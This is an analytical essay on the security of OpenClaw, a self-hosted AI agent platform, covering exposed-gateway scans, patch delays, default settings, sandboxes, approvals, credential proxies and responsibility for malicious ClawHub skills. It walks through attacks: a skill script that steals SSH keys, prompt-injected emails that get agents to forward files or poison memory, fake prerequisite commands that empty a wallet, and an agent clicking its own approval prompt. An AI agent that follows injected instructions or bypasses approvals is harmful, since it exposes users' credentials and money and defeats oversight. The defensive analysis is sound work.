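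Older projects have the same problem. The programming tool curl ended its payments for bug reports in January because so many were worthless. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the programme's first week of searching with AI turned up hundreds of bugs in 19 open-source projects, and that maintainers must now sort real flaws from plausible false ones. If a week can turn up that many bugs elsewhere, OpenClaw's total partly reflects how many people were looking, and a similar program with ten advisories might have been searched less.

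Critics take the vulnerability counts as proof of bad code. The flyingpenguin blog post *OpenClaw is Cooked* (2026) counts 433 CVEs and argues that one type of flaw, a missing permission check, returns with every new messaging app that OpenClaw supports. This pattern is better evidence than the total, and the audit gives it some support. When the same few mistakes keep appearing in different places, the developers are probably adding features faster than they can apply their own security rules.

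AI may also be writing incomplete fixes. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious flaws in a range of simulated situations. The models seldom blocked every way to exploit a flaw without also changing how the program behaved. The sample was small, the researchers chose complex flaws, and newer models have since surpassed both. OpenClaw's list of protected settings needed a second repair within days, which is consistent with these results, but there is no evidence that AI wrote the first repair.

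### Counting installations on the open internet

A website can attack a gateway even when only the computer running it can reach it. Some operators make the gateway reachable from anywhere, usually so that they can use it while away. MITRE (2026), an American non-profit that catalogues attacks, reports that by 25 January a researcher had found hundreds of exposed control panels, some of which gave access to credentials.

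Companies that scan the internet soon published much larger counts of exposed installations. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) gave the first widely quoted count. Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))* reported results from the security company Bitsight, and Penligent's *The headline is about infrastructure, not autonomy* compared several counts, including SecurityScorecard's. Later figures come from longform.social, AI Insight Log's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online*, Cyera, and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), which summarises an Axios article.

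| Date in 2026 | Scanner | Count | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control panels with "Moltbot" or "Clawdbot" in the page title |
| 27 January to 8 February | Bitsight | Over 30,000 | Installations seen during the period |
| From February | SecurityScorecard | Over 40,000, then 135,000, then 220,000 | Exposed control panels, on a counter updated every 15 minutes |
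| 31 March | Censys | 63,070 | Live installations |
| April | OpenClaw Exposure Watchboard | 250,586 | Entries in a public list |
| May | Shodan | Over 65,000 | Publicly accessible installations |
| May | ZoomEye | Over 180,000 | Publicly accessible installations |
| October | Censys | Over 54,000 | Exposed control panels |

The first count was probably too low. Censys searched for the project's two old names one day after it was renamed OpenClaw, so the search would have missed any installation that had already updated.

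Some of the later counts are probably too high. Shodan and ZoomEye, two search engines for internet-connected machines, gave counts that differed almost threefold in the same month. They may differ in how long they keep listing a machine after it disappears, or in how they recognise OpenClaw. clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) appears to have added the two counts together, which double-counts every machine that both engines found.

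Censys is the only company with counts of exposed installations spanning most of the year. Its count tripled between January and March, and its latest, from October, was about 14% below March's. The searches may not have been identical, but they suggest that tens of thousands of installations are exposed at any one time, not hundreds of thousands. In March, about half were on servers rented from the Chinese companies Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, so many of these assistants don't run on a laptop at home.

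A scanner can find a control panel without being able to use it. Most of the installations that Censys found in January still required a token, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet* (2026). A few months later, flyingpenguin put the share of installations with no login at 63%. That figure is hard to reconcile with OpenClaw's default of refusing outside connections until a login works, unless a great many operators turned the protection off or used setups that bypass it. I would not rely on the 63% without a second scan that tested the same thing.

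An exposed gateway that requires a login is still at risk whenever someone finds a way to bypass the login, because the operator has to update before an attacker tries it.

### Why fixes arrive late

OpenClaw's maintainers often publish a fix within a day, but each operator then has to install it, and by that time attackers can read about the flaw too. A company that runs a service itself can install a fix once for all its customers.

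Version 2026.1.29 fixed three serious flaws, including the one that let a website steal the gateway's token. HEAL Security reported that in February, after this release, SecurityScorecard found 78% of exposed installations still running versions that predate the name OpenClaw. The figure covers only a few weeks and only machines visible from the internet, and nobody has comparable data for laptops at home. Owners may have set up some of the exposed machines for an afternoon and forgotten them.

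People are similarly slow to update other self-hosted software. In October, Censys found nearly 114,000 exposed installations of n8n, a program for automating office work, and about 77,000 of them (68%) were running versions with critical flaws.

Updating quickly is also risky, because an update can deliver malicious code. The University of Toronto advises people to turn off automatic downloads for programs that update through npm, as OpenClaw does, and to review each package before installing it. This would protect against a malicious release but leave known flaws unpatched for longer. Few ordinary users could review OpenClaw's releases as fast as they come out. The long-term support version should help, because operators can install its security fixes without taking thousands of other changes.

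## Limiting the damage a skill can do

Scanners miss some malicious skills, and operators install fixes late. Operators can reduce the resulting damage by limiting what a hostile skill can reach once it runs. OpenClaw has many settings for this, but the most important ones are off by default.

Suppose a user installs `day-planner`, a skill for an online calendar. Its script, `calendar.py`, reads and changes events as promised, but one extra line sends an attacker the user's SSH key, a file in the home folder that lets its holder log in to the user's servers. Neither the registry's scanners nor the model has detected the extra line. The user asks what is on the calendar for Thursday, and the agent runs the script.

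### The default settings

As of late November 2026, an ordinary OpenClaw installation started with the settings below, according to OpenClaw's security overview and *Exec approvals*. The sandbox setting comes from OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which predates version 2.0, but TechSpot reported that 2.0 left that setting unchanged.

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's network address | Local only | Only programs on the same computer can connect |
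| Private messages from strangers | Pairing | Most channels send a code and ignore the message |
| Group chats | Allowlist | The agent responds only in groups on a list |
| `security`, for commands on the gateway's computer or a node | `full` | Any command can run, whether or not it is on a list |
| `ask` | `off` | Commands don't wait for permission |
| `askFallback` | `deny` | If another rule requires permission and nobody can give it, the command doesn't run |
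| Sandbox mode | `off` | Commands run on the computer itself |

With these settings, the theft succeeds and the calendar works. The script runs with the user's own access, so it can read the key. The rules on strangers and incoming connections don't block the theft, because the owner made the request and the script opens an outgoing connection.

OpenClaw calls its defaults "conservative" and tells operators, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape." It has some grounds for this. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* reports that, since 2.0, the setup program also stops any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without a login. But these protections all concern who can reach the assistant.

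OpenClaw's maintainers describe the lack of approval prompts as the default for a single trusted operator and as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". This argument is reasonable up to a point, because moving one dentist appointment can take several commands, and a user who has to approve each one might find it just as easy to edit the calendar directly. In Fortune (2026), the researcher Shea-Blymyer called the trade-off a "fundamental tension", since wider access makes such agents both more enjoyable and more dangerous.

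The default may once have been stricter, since a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from spring 2026 states that running without approval "is now the default host behavior".

The Register criticised OpenClaw's default settings on the day version 2.0 came out. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an automated summary of the article, the two main complaints were that the sandbox was still off by default and that a new store for passwords and keys saved them to disk unencrypted. The summary also criticises OpenClaw for relying on users to configure their own security. Version 2.0 may have made it harder for them to do so, because OpenClaw moved much of the configuration out of the first setup to let people start chatting sooner. A new user can now have a working assistant without seeing the sandbox setting.

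ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a blogger's small test of OpenClaw's default settings, using version 2026.9.3 and a small local model on a Mac mini. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its workspace, though it refused one request to create a file there. Before the test, OpenClaw's own audit command had flagged the disabled sandbox as a critical problem. An operator who runs the audit can therefore learn of the problem, but nothing prevents an operator from skipping it and running the agent without a sandbox.

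The Register's argument is more convincing about skills. OpenClaw's defaults suit a person who uses only the skills that ship with it and gives the agent little outside text to read. But "in good shape" is too generous for someone who installs strangers' skills from ClawHub, because that person is choosing to let those skills in.

### Taking tools away

An operator can list the tools that an agent may use or the ones it may not. If the agent has no shell tool, it can't run `calendar.py`, so the key is safe but the calendar skill doesn't work. If a plugin provides only tools for reading and changing events, the agent can still use the calendar through it. This is a good arrangement, though the operator then has to trust the plugin's code, which runs inside the gateway.

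Partial restrictions are easy to get wrong. An operator might forbid the tools for writing and editing files but leave the shell available, which can also write files. OpenClaw's audit checks for this combination. The optional setting `tools.fs.workspaceOnly` has a similar gap, because it keeps the file tools inside the agent's workspace but doesn't restrict shell commands.

The operator can also use an *install policy* to control which skills get installed. Before each installation or update, OpenClaw runs a program the operator chooses, and that program can block it. If the program crashes or takes too long, OpenClaw blocks the installation. The feature is off by default and somebody has to write the program, so it will mostly suit companies with a list of approved skills. An install policy would not help if the person who approved `day-planner` had also missed the extra line.

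### Asking before a command runs

Exec approvals require a person's permission for some or all shell commands. In `ask` mode, any command that isn't on the agent's list needs permission. In `allowlist` mode, OpenClaw blocks those commands without asking. In `auto` mode, an automatic reviewer can allow a low- or medium-risk command once, refuse it, or pass the decision to the user.

In `ask` mode, the user who asked about Thursday sees a request to run `python3 calendar.py` and the folder it would run in, but not the contents of the script. The user would expect this command from a calendar skill and will probably approve it. Approval allows both the theft and the calendar lookup, while refusal blocks both.

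Approvals work better when the harmful step is visible. If the attacker had instead written an instruction in SKILL.md to upload the key with a separate command, the user could have refused that command and still approved the one for the calendar. OpenClaw also tries to check that a script hasn't changed between the approval and the run. This check is meant to catch a last-minute swap, so it doesn't help with `calendar.py`, which was malicious from the start.

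The approvals also cover only commands, so an agent with a file-reading tool and a messaging tool could read the key and send it to someone without running a command.

A list of permitted commands can also be too broad. For example, an entry that allows `python3` with any arguments allows any Python program. An operator can restrict an entry to particular arguments, and an optional setting requires approval for code typed directly into a command. Another option, `autoAllowSkills`, permits the programs that installed skills refer to on nodes, so the author of a malicious skill could apparently get a program permitted by naming it as a requirement. An operator who wants a strict list should leave that option off.

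People pay less attention to approval requests when they get many of them. A user who has approved 40 harmless calendar commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls this "approval fatigue" and presents sandboxing as a way to reduce the number of prompts.

Requiring approval causes the most trouble for jobs that run while the user is away. OpenClaw sends approval requests from scheduled jobs only to its browser app, its own phone and computer apps, and other connected approval programs, not to messaging apps. If none of these is connected, it refuses the command immediately. The parent in the earlier example, who uses the assistant only through Telegram, could stop getting homework reminders after turning approvals on.

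The user can answer such a request with "Always allow", which creates a lasting permission for that exact command in that job. If the command changes by even one character, the permission no longer applies. But a job that runs an editable script generally needs approval every time, so a daily summary from `calendar.py` would probably require a click each morning. These rules are sensible, because someone could rewrite a script after the user approves it, but they remove much of the convenience of an assistant that works unattended.

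An agent that controls the screen might click the approval button itself. OpenClaw's Mac app hides its approval windows from one screen-control tool and blocks the agent's own mouse and keyboard input while a request is open. These measures don't cover browser automation or other companies' tools. OpenClaw advises operators against combining approvals with unrestricted screen control if they don't trust the model.

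### Running commands in a sandbox

A sandbox can limit the damage even if nobody spots the theft. When the operator turns it on, OpenClaw by default uses Docker to run the agent's shell and file tools inside an isolated environment called a container. The container has no network connection, and the tools inside it can't access the agent's normal workspace. OpenClaw copies the skills into the container so that the agent can still use them.

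The calendar skill needs the internet, so the operator has to connect the container to a network and pass in the calendar login separately. The calendar then works, but the theft of the SSH key fails because the file is not in the container. By default, OpenClaw also blocks the operator from adding the folder where SSH keys are usually stored and several other folders that hold credentials.

`calendar.py` can still send out whatever is in the container, including the calendar login that the operator just put there. An attacker who no longer has access to the servers may therefore still get into the calendar. Sharing a large folder with the container for convenience could expose more, since the script can read everything in it.

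Docker containers in OpenClaw have the network off by default. Inside such a container, the script can't read the SSH key or contact the attacker's server. It can't contact the online calendar either, so the skill stops working. A calendar stored as a file on the computer would still work if the operator shared that file with the container. The photo-shrinking skill from earlier would also still work because it doesn't need the internet.

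The agent can still send messages when the container's network is off, because the gateway that sends them runs outside the container. A script could print private text from a shared folder, along with an instruction to post it in a chat, and a model that followed the instruction could send the text out. Preventing this requires restricting the messaging and web tools too.

*Docker Sandbox*, an add-on by one developer, is meant to give network access only to commands that need it. According to *Docker Sandbox*, a command that starts with `gh`, the program for working with GitHub, runs in a container with internet access and a GitHub login. Commands not on its network list run in a second container with no network. In the calendar example, the operator would have to put `calendar.py` on that list, which would let the script's extra line connect as well. The split protects against skills that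 don't need internet access, but it can't block a script's malicious connections while allowing its legitimate ones.

Sandboxes also take work to set up. The user has to install Docker, and anyone who installed OpenClaw through npm also has to build the container image by hand. The standard image includes Python but not Node, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, so some skills fail until the user adds it. Installing a missing program from inside the container fails because the container has no network access and its system files are read-only. A user who keeps running into these errors may turn the sandbox off.

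Two settings can protect less than the operator thinks. The `non-main` mode sandboxes group chats and other separate sessions but not the agent's main session. *Elevated* mode lets a permitted person have the agent run commands outside the sandbox. OpenClaw calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary", and the flaws that Cyera found in April let attackers reach files outside it.

### Keeping credentials away from the agent

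Even in a working sandbox, `day-planner` can steal the calendar login, because its script needs it. A safer design lets the script use the login without receiving it.

By default, OpenClaw lets operators store passwords and keys as plain text in its configuration files, though it warns that an agent with access to those files can read them. Operators can instead use a *SecretRef*, an entry that points to a secret stored elsewhere. OpenClaw then loads the secret into memory when it starts. Operators have to switch each credential separately, and the agent can still read any old copy left in a file.

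Version 2.0 added protection against a common way of leaking secrets. Previously, a user who typed an API key into the chat could leave it in the transcript, where any agent with access could find it. According to TechSpot, a user can now enter a password in a masked form, which keeps it out of the chat history and the text the model receives. Operators can also fetch secrets from the password manager 1Password.

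The Register's complaint about unencrypted storage is fair, but encryption would solve only part of the problem. It would protect the secrets if someone stole the laptop's disk or copied an old backup. It would do less against a program that runs under the user's own account while OpenClaw is using the secrets. The Mac malware in ClawHavoc got past Apple's encrypted keychain with a fake password request. With OpenClaw's defaults, a hostile skill can read the secrets file without tricking the user.

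The more useful addition for this example is an optional proxy, a program that outgoing network requests pass through. Build Fast with AI reports that it can restrict a protected secret to approved destinations. The script would send a placeholder instead of the calendar login, and the proxy would insert the real login only in requests to the calendar service. The extra line in `calendar.py` would then send the attacker only the placeholder, and the calendar would still work.

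Auth0, which sells login services, describes a similar design for OpenClaw. The design keeps logins in the operating system's protected storage and lets a Gmail login connect only to Google's own addresses. A skill that got hold of the login couldn't use this system to send it to any other address. Auth0 has a product to sell and gives no test results, but the principle is sound.

Neither design stops a skill from misusing the service it is meant to use. `calendar.py` could delete every event, or copy private notes into a new event and invite the attacker to it. Both requests would go to an approved address with a valid login. The user can limit this only if the calendar service offers narrower permissions, such as read-only access, but an assistant with read-only access can't move appointments.

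### Separate agents, accounts and machines

An operator can also give the risky work to a separate agent. One agent could handle private files and have no skills from ClawHub, while a second could run `day-planner` in a sandbox with few tools. This requires little beyond some configuration, but the user has to remember which agent to ask.

Separate agents protect the key only if the second one is confined. If both run without a sandbox under the same system account, `calendar.py` can read the same home folder whichever agent starts it, so it still steals the key while the calendar works normally.

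A separate gateway under its own system account is a stronger barrier, because the operating system already stops one account from reading another's private files, and SSH keys are normally private. If the user creates a new account for the assistant, `calendar.py` runs under that account and can't open the key in the user's home folder. The skill can still use the calendar once the new account has a calendar login. Of all these measures, this one probably gives the most protection for the effort, because it needs neither a new machine nor a container. But the user has to share or copy every file the assistant should work on, and a flaw in the operating system could let a program in one account get into the other.

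1Password describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, then "got spooked by how much it could touch" and moved it to a dedicated Mac mini. The customer also gave the assistant its own email address and password-manager account, "as if it were a new hire".

On such a machine, the calendar skill can run with the default settings, with no sandbox or prompts. It works because the owner shares the calendar with the assistant's account. The attacker cannot steal the owner's key, because it is on the laptop, but could still take any key that belongs to the assistant, read the shared calendar and use the assistant's email account. To recover, the owner would erase the Mac mini and cancel the assistant's logins. The owner's mailbox and passwords would be safe as long as they had never been on that machine.

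This separation requires a second computer and a second set of accounts. It is also inconvenient, because the user has to share things with an assistant that can't look in their mailbox. People will be tempted to undo the separation bit by bit. If the owner later connects the laptop as a node to fetch a document, nodes also run any command without asking by default, so `calendar.py` or a command like it could reach the key after all. Logging in to a personal account in the Mac mini's browser has a similar effect, because an agent with browser access can act through that account.

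Someone else can provide the separate machine. The United Nations University built a service that gives each student or hackathon participant an OpenClaw workspace in a hardened container. Users need no security knowledge, but they have to trust whoever runs the service, and they give up running the assistant on their own computer.

### Platforms that isolate from the start

With OpenClaw, the user has to find these settings and turn them on. Some alternatives isolate the agent by default. NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw's agent in a sandbox.

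In the calendar example, both should protect the SSH key unless someone shares its folder with the agent. Both would still have to connect the skill to the online calendar and give it a way to log in, so the outcome should be close to that of OpenClaw's sandbox with network access. Their advantage is that this protection is on by default, while a user who keeps OpenClaw's default settings loses the key.

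OpenClaw's own sandbox can also use OpenShell instead of Docker. In OpenShell's default `mirror` mode, OpenClaw copies the workspace into the sandbox before a command and copies changes back afterwards. If the operator has let the sandbox write to the workspace, a hostile script could alter the agent's files there, and OpenClaw would copy the changes back to the user's computer.

A default setting can also open one security hole while closing another, as happened when NemoClaw's installer exposed the local model to the network. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes isolation options ranging from a sandbox around each command to a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. With stronger isolation, someone generally has to restore more connections by hand and check each one.

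The OpenClaw Foundation now has a separate version for companies, OpenClaw Enterprise. Lin (2026), in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, concedes that most IT departments ban platforms like OpenClaw outright. The enterprise version is meant to persuade them to allow it, with firm boundaries between trusted and untrusted work, sandboxes, detailed permissions and reviews by a language model. It began at OpenAI, and Red Hat and NVIDIA have since helped to develop it. In September, Lin considered it ready for internal trials, with a 1.0 release due later in the year. Home users still get the ordinary version with its default settings.

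*Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes how OpenAI runs such agents itself, combining trusted control services, the sandboxing from its coding agent Codex, and agent identity. Giving an agent its own identity applies the "new hire" idea to a company. Administrators can grant the agent logins and cancel them without changing any employee's account.

Even with this isolation, OpenAI's agents have full access to codebases and plugins, Lin writes. One of them, Androidclaw, can trace a fault reported in a chat, write the fix and merge it into the company's code. A malicious skill in an isolated agent might never reach an employee's SSH key, but it could try to change the code that the agent maintains.

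## Who controls what, and who answers for it

Most of OpenClaw's protections against a hostile skill work only if the operator turns them on. No single party controls the whole system, so whether it is fair to leave this to operators depends partly on what the other parties could have done.

### A closed assistant and an open one

Suppose one company makes an assistant, hosts it on its own servers and runs its extension store. If an extension turns out to steal passwords, customers know whom to complain to, and the company can remove the extension from the store and from every customer's account, update the software overnight and email everyone who installed it.

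With OpenClaw, different people hold these powers, and nobody holds some of them. The maintainers can publish a fixed version but can't install it on anyone's computer. ClawHub's operators can withdraw a skill, but people who already have it keep their copies. OpenClaw has no list of its users to warn, because its update checks don't identify them.

| Party | Can see | Can change | Promises or disclaims |
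|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The code and reports of flaws, but not what happens on users' machines | Future releases and their default settings | Aim to fix flaws quickly, but give no warranty |
| Registry operator | Uploaded skills and publishers' accounts, but not what a skill downloads later | Rankings, labels, downloads and publishers' access | Blocks releases judged malicious, but warns that a "Pass" doesn't replace the user's judgement |
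| Skill authors | Their own files and scan results, plus anything the skill sends them | New versions, and any page of theirs that the skill reads | Only what they write in the description or licence |
| Model providers | Everything the assistant sends them for a task, but nothing if the model runs locally | How the model behaves and who may use it | Terms often leave users responsible for the output |
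| Users | Their own files, settings and records of tool calls | Settings, skills, logins and updates on their machine | Promise nothing, but usually bear the loss |

These roles overlap. The OpenClaw project manages both the software and ClawHub. OpenAI employs Steinberger, donates to the foundation and sells models that OpenClaw users can choose. Its GPT-5.5 model also produced nearly all of the ClawHub verdicts published in May. OpenAI therefore has some influence over most of the roles in the table, but it has not taken responsibility for OpenClaw as a product.

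Companies with closed products don't necessarily promise more. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) examines the terms of service of AI coding tools. Replit accepts no liability for the accuracy of content on its service, and GitHub's terms for Copilot make users fully responsible for its suggestions. *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) quotes a clause in GitHub's business terms, headed "Shared Responsibility", that makes customers "solely responsible" for any agent they create. The advantage of a closed product is mainly that the company controls it and can stop a harm from spreading, whether or not it accepts the blame.

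### What OpenClaw counts as a vulnerability

OpenClaw's MIT licence provides the software "as is", without warranty, and disclaims the authors' liability for damage. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that accepting such terms, commercial or open source, makes the user responsible for safe use and leaves the provider responsible only for serious bugs. If so, the provider's responsibility depends largely on what counts as a bug, and OpenClaw's maintainers decide that themselves.

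Their definition is in OpenClaw's *Security Policy*. In a copy from June 2026, they exclude these cases, among others:

- prompt injection that doesn't get past a login, tool rule, approval or sandbox
- one user of a shared gateway reading another's sessions
- a malicious plugin using the gateway's access after the operator has installed it
- commands running on the computer itself because the sandbox is off
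- exposure of the gateway to the public internet
- harm from using OpenClaw in ways that its documentation advises against

A project that receives 12 reports a day needs some rule like this. In OpenClaw's account of its security work up to April, Steinberger describes the need for "a triage tool, not a magical sandbox". Maintainers can use the exclusions to decide which reports need a fix, but users can't assume that an excluded danger is rare, because several are common. For example, tens of thousands of gateways were reachable from the internet this year.

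OpenClaw also treats anyone who can edit its configuration as a trusted operator. Under the default settings, that includes the script in `day-planner`, the calendar skill that steals an SSH key, because the script runs under the user's own account and can rewrite the configuration file. This is technically sound, since a program with that much access could do worse things than change OpenClaw's settings. But "trusted" means only that OpenClaw has no defence left against the script. In May, OpenClaw advised operators to "treat skill folders as trusted code". Following this advice means checking a stranger's skill as carefully as a stranger's program, but one-click installation from a registry discourages such care.

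People who report flaws have to do a lot of the work. The June policy requires eight items in each report, including a technical reproduction of the flaw, its demonstrated impact and advice on how to fix it. Reports without these three go to the back of the queue. OpenClaw does not pay for reports. In its February policy, it called the project "a labor of love" with no bug bounty (a payment for reporting a flaw) and no budget for one, and it used the same words in June. The foundation has since hired staff and attracted large donors, but OpenClaw's list of blog posts in November included no announcement of a bounty.

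OpenClaw's lack of a bug bounty is defensible. The curl project stopped paying for reports because of worthless submissions, and OpenClaw already rejects more than half of the reports it receives. Limiting a bounty to researchers with a record of valid reports might avoid this problem, but someone would still have to pay for it.

### Why prompt injection alone does not count

In February, OpenClaw's policy excluded "prompt injection attacks". By June, the maintainers had narrowed the exclusion to attacks that use only prompt injection and bypass no other protection.

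OpenClaw's maintainers assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, so security has to come from logins, tool rules, sandboxes and other parts of the system that work even when the model issues a harmful request. If a hostile email leads the agent to request a forbidden command and OpenClaw runs it, one of those parts has failed and a programmer can repair it. If the email leads the agent to send a file that the operator's settings allow it to send, every rule has worked as written. The maintainers then have no faulty code to correct, and a differently worded email might manipulate the model again.

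This works well for sorting reports. An attacker could have exploited the four flaws Cyera reported in April by starting with a prompt injection. The maintainers accepted and fixed all four because each involved a broken protection.

The reasoning is less satisfactory for someone who uses the default settings, because they include few protections that an attack could break. If an email gets the parent's assistant, which reads school notices, to forward a bank statement, the theft isn't a vulnerability by OpenClaw's definition, because there was no sandbox or approval requirement to get around. The parent could report the same theft as a vulnerability if they had forbidden the assistant to send mail and the email had got around that rule. Counts of OpenClaw's advisories therefore don't measure the risk of one of the most likely attacks on an ordinary user.

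Under the June policy, an agent's memory files are "trusted local operator state", and anyone who can edit them has already crossed the trust boundary. But the model writes to these files, and OpenClaw does not trust the model. In Walsh's test, the attacker got the agent to write a false claim into `MEMORY.md` just by sending emails.

The maintainers treated protected settings differently from memory files, rating the model's ability to change those settings as a high-severity flaw. This distinction is defensible because settings determine what the agent can do, while memory influences only what the model attempts, and OpenClaw is already designed for a model that may attempt anything. But that reasoning also implies that memory files deserve no more trust than an email.

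Some of these problems are also ordinary programming faults that a developer could fix without solving prompt injection in general. One example is the loss of the untrusted-text markers in Walsh's test. OpenClaw has a category for such faults, "hardening finding", which it uses for quoted text from unapproved senders. Reports of poisoned memory should be treated the same way. The policy currently excludes them, so maintainers may close them without fixing anything.

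### A stolen wallet

Suppose that in May 2026 a user who keeps cryptocurrency in a browser wallet installs one of the two fake TradingView assistants that Unit 42 found on ClawHub. The registry has marked the skill "Pass." The skill's instructions require a helper program, so the agent gives the user a command, which the user pastes into the Terminal. The program copies the wallet's keys, and an hour later the wallet is empty. Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed.

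The attacker is to blame but probably can't be found. Of the others, the user had the last chance to stop the theft. Refusing the command would have taken no effort, but the user would have needed a reason to doubt an instruction that came from their own assistant and a skill that had passed an audit. Keeping the wallet on another device would have prevented the theft even if the user fell for the trick, but that costs some money and is less convenient, and the user would have had to anticipate the danger.

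The maintainers could have done little in this scenario, because a sandbox limits the agent's commands and here the user ran the command. They could have made OpenClaw show a warning whenever a skill requires an outside program, but many legitimate skills, including `photo-shrink`, would trigger it too. If the agent had run the command itself, a sandbox turned on by default would have kept the wallet out of reach. That default would also have broken skills and required extra setup for many people who are never attacked.

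The model provider had a chance to catch the malicious SKILL.md, because the file passed through its servers as part of the prompt. In Trend Micro's test, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised a similar trick and stopped, while the older GPT-4o did not. A provider can train a model once to recognise fake prerequisites for all its customers, but the model will sometimes refuse an honest installer, and the training can't help users who choose a weaker model. A provider could also look for the same malicious text across many customers' requests, but people who chose a personal assistant for privacy might object.

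ClawHub's operators could have stopped the theft more easily than anyone else. They could have held every skill that asked users to paste an encoded command from a text-sharing page until a person had looked at it. The trick had been public since Koi's February report, and the hold would probably have affected few honest authors, since few need users to do this. Having people review every release would have required a large staff. At ten minutes a release, 1,000 releases a day would keep about 21 people busy for eight hours each, and OpenClaw says it scans thousands a day.

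Expecting ClawHub to have such a rule would have been unreasonable in late January, when the first malicious skills appeared. By May, the registry was mainly responsible for the failure, and the "Pass" made it worse.

ClawHub also has less control over a skill once it is installed. OpenClaw's security roadmap, *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, describes how ClawHub can quarantine or revoke a release, after which OpenClaw refuses to install it. The roadmap mentions no way to remove copies that people already have.

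Someone harmed by a skill has no obvious place to complain. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that platforms rarely have a clear way to assign responsibility when a third party's skill does harm. Even establishing what happened may be difficult, because the records are on the computer that the attacker controlled. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists traceability among the platform's open problems.

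### Operators, defaults and labels

One view is that operators chose a powerful tool and are responsible for configuring it. They get the software for free, run it on their own machines for their own benefit, and can read in its documentation that no setup is "perfectly secure". Letting an agent run any command is reasonable on an empty Mac mini but reckless on a laptop with a crypto wallet, and only the operator knows which kind of machine a given gateway is running on. If the maintainers chose the settings for everyone, they would take away the control that attracted many people to OpenClaw.

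This is persuasive for an operator who understands the choice. But version 2.0 lets people start chatting without seeing the sandbox setting, and OpenClaw's audience is no longer limited to engineers. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), a good share of the people whose first code changes the project accepted are not developers. Developers probably make up an even smaller share of its ordinary users.

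Others argue that maintainers are responsible for the defaults because defaults determine what happens to most people. A maintainer can change the risk for every new installation by editing one line, while thousands of users would each have to find and fix the problem themselves. Maintainers also know far more about the dangers than a new user does. They tell people that the defaults leave them "in good shape", so they can't put all the blame on someone who believed it.

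Steinberger's complaint about a critical paper, *Agents of Chaos*, shows how much the defaults matter. In the study, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in early 2026. According to OpenClaw, they gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then wrote as if users got this "out of the box". An ordinary installation doesn't grant administrator rights, but it does come with broad shell access and no sandbox.

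The maintainers' best reply is that a strict default protects few people if most of them find it annoying and turn it off. GitHub reports that users complained about tighter restrictions on the agent's workspace, while looser ones risked security incidents. OpenClaw has found that users who see too many approval requests soon switch to a mode without any.

This is a good argument against asking permission for every command, but a weaker one against a sandbox, which mostly works without asking the user anything. The maintainers have also been willing to inconvenience users for security. Steinberger admits in his post that some fixes removed features from regular users, although most of the hardening was against multi-user threats those users would never face. Similar inconvenience to protect against malicious skills, which single users do face, would be at least as easy to justify. For example,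 OpenClaw could leave its own skills unrestricted and sandbox those from ClawHub unless the operator decides otherwise. Since an agent can mix instructions from several skills in one run, this would take real engineering work, and some skills would stop working at first.

The third view holds that a registry claiming authority over what can be trusted must take care that its labels are accurate. ClawHub ranks skills, calculates scores and awards a "Pass", so it can't say that users choose at their own risk, as a site that only stored files could. Silverfort's test showed that both people and agents rely on these results. OpenClaw also says that ClawHub "has to be the authority" on whether a plugin from its registry can be trusted.

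If every wrong label created a duty, the safest course for a registry's operators would be to scan and label nothing, which would leave users worse off. The duties should therefore match what the registry claims and has the resources to do. ClawHub can't guarantee that a skill is harmless, but it can be expected to act quickly on known attack patterns, correct a wrong "Pass" once someone reports it, and avoid ranking skills by numbers that anyone can fake. Whether courts would impose such duties is a separate question.

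The three views conflict less than their supporters tend to suggest, because an operator who connects a wallet to a test installation, a maintainer who leaves the sandbox off and a registry that approves a skill that uses a known trick have each made a separate mistake. The user who followed the defaults and the labels is the least responsible but currently bears nearly all of the loss.

### What openness adds and removes

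Because OpenClaw's code is public, outsiders can inspect it without asking. AISLE began inspecting it on its own initiative, observing in February that "very few" people had audited a program with so many users. Oasis Security, Cyera and Trail of Bits later found dozens of flaws between them, and the maintainers fixed several within a day. Outsiders can also add what the project lacks. SecurityWeek's *OpenClaw Security Issues Continue as SecureClaw Open Source Tool Debuts* (2026) reported on a free tool that an outsider built to make OpenClaw safer.

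Attackers can read the code and each fix too, so openness helps most when users update promptly, which many don't. A closed company can avoid the delay by forcing updates, but then everyone receives the bad releases as well. OpenClaw had two such releases in April, 2026.4.24 and 2026.4.29, which its blog discusses in *OpenClaw Had a Rough Week*. A later post covers why its updates were hard to get right. An operator who waits a week can let others discover such problems, at the risk of running a version with a known flaw. The long-term support version makes this choice easier, but the operator still has to know that it exists and select it.

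A recall mechanism could be useful without giving the maintainers full control. ClawHub could publish a signed list of malicious releases, and each gateway could check it daily and disable any matching skill until the operator decides what to do. The user could also turn the check off. This would have little effect on malware that had already run, but it could stop a skill like `calendar.py` from stealing a new login every day for months. It could also miss skills and plugins that people install from GitHub or a file. OpenClaw accepts this limit because it "should not pretend users do not own their own machines".

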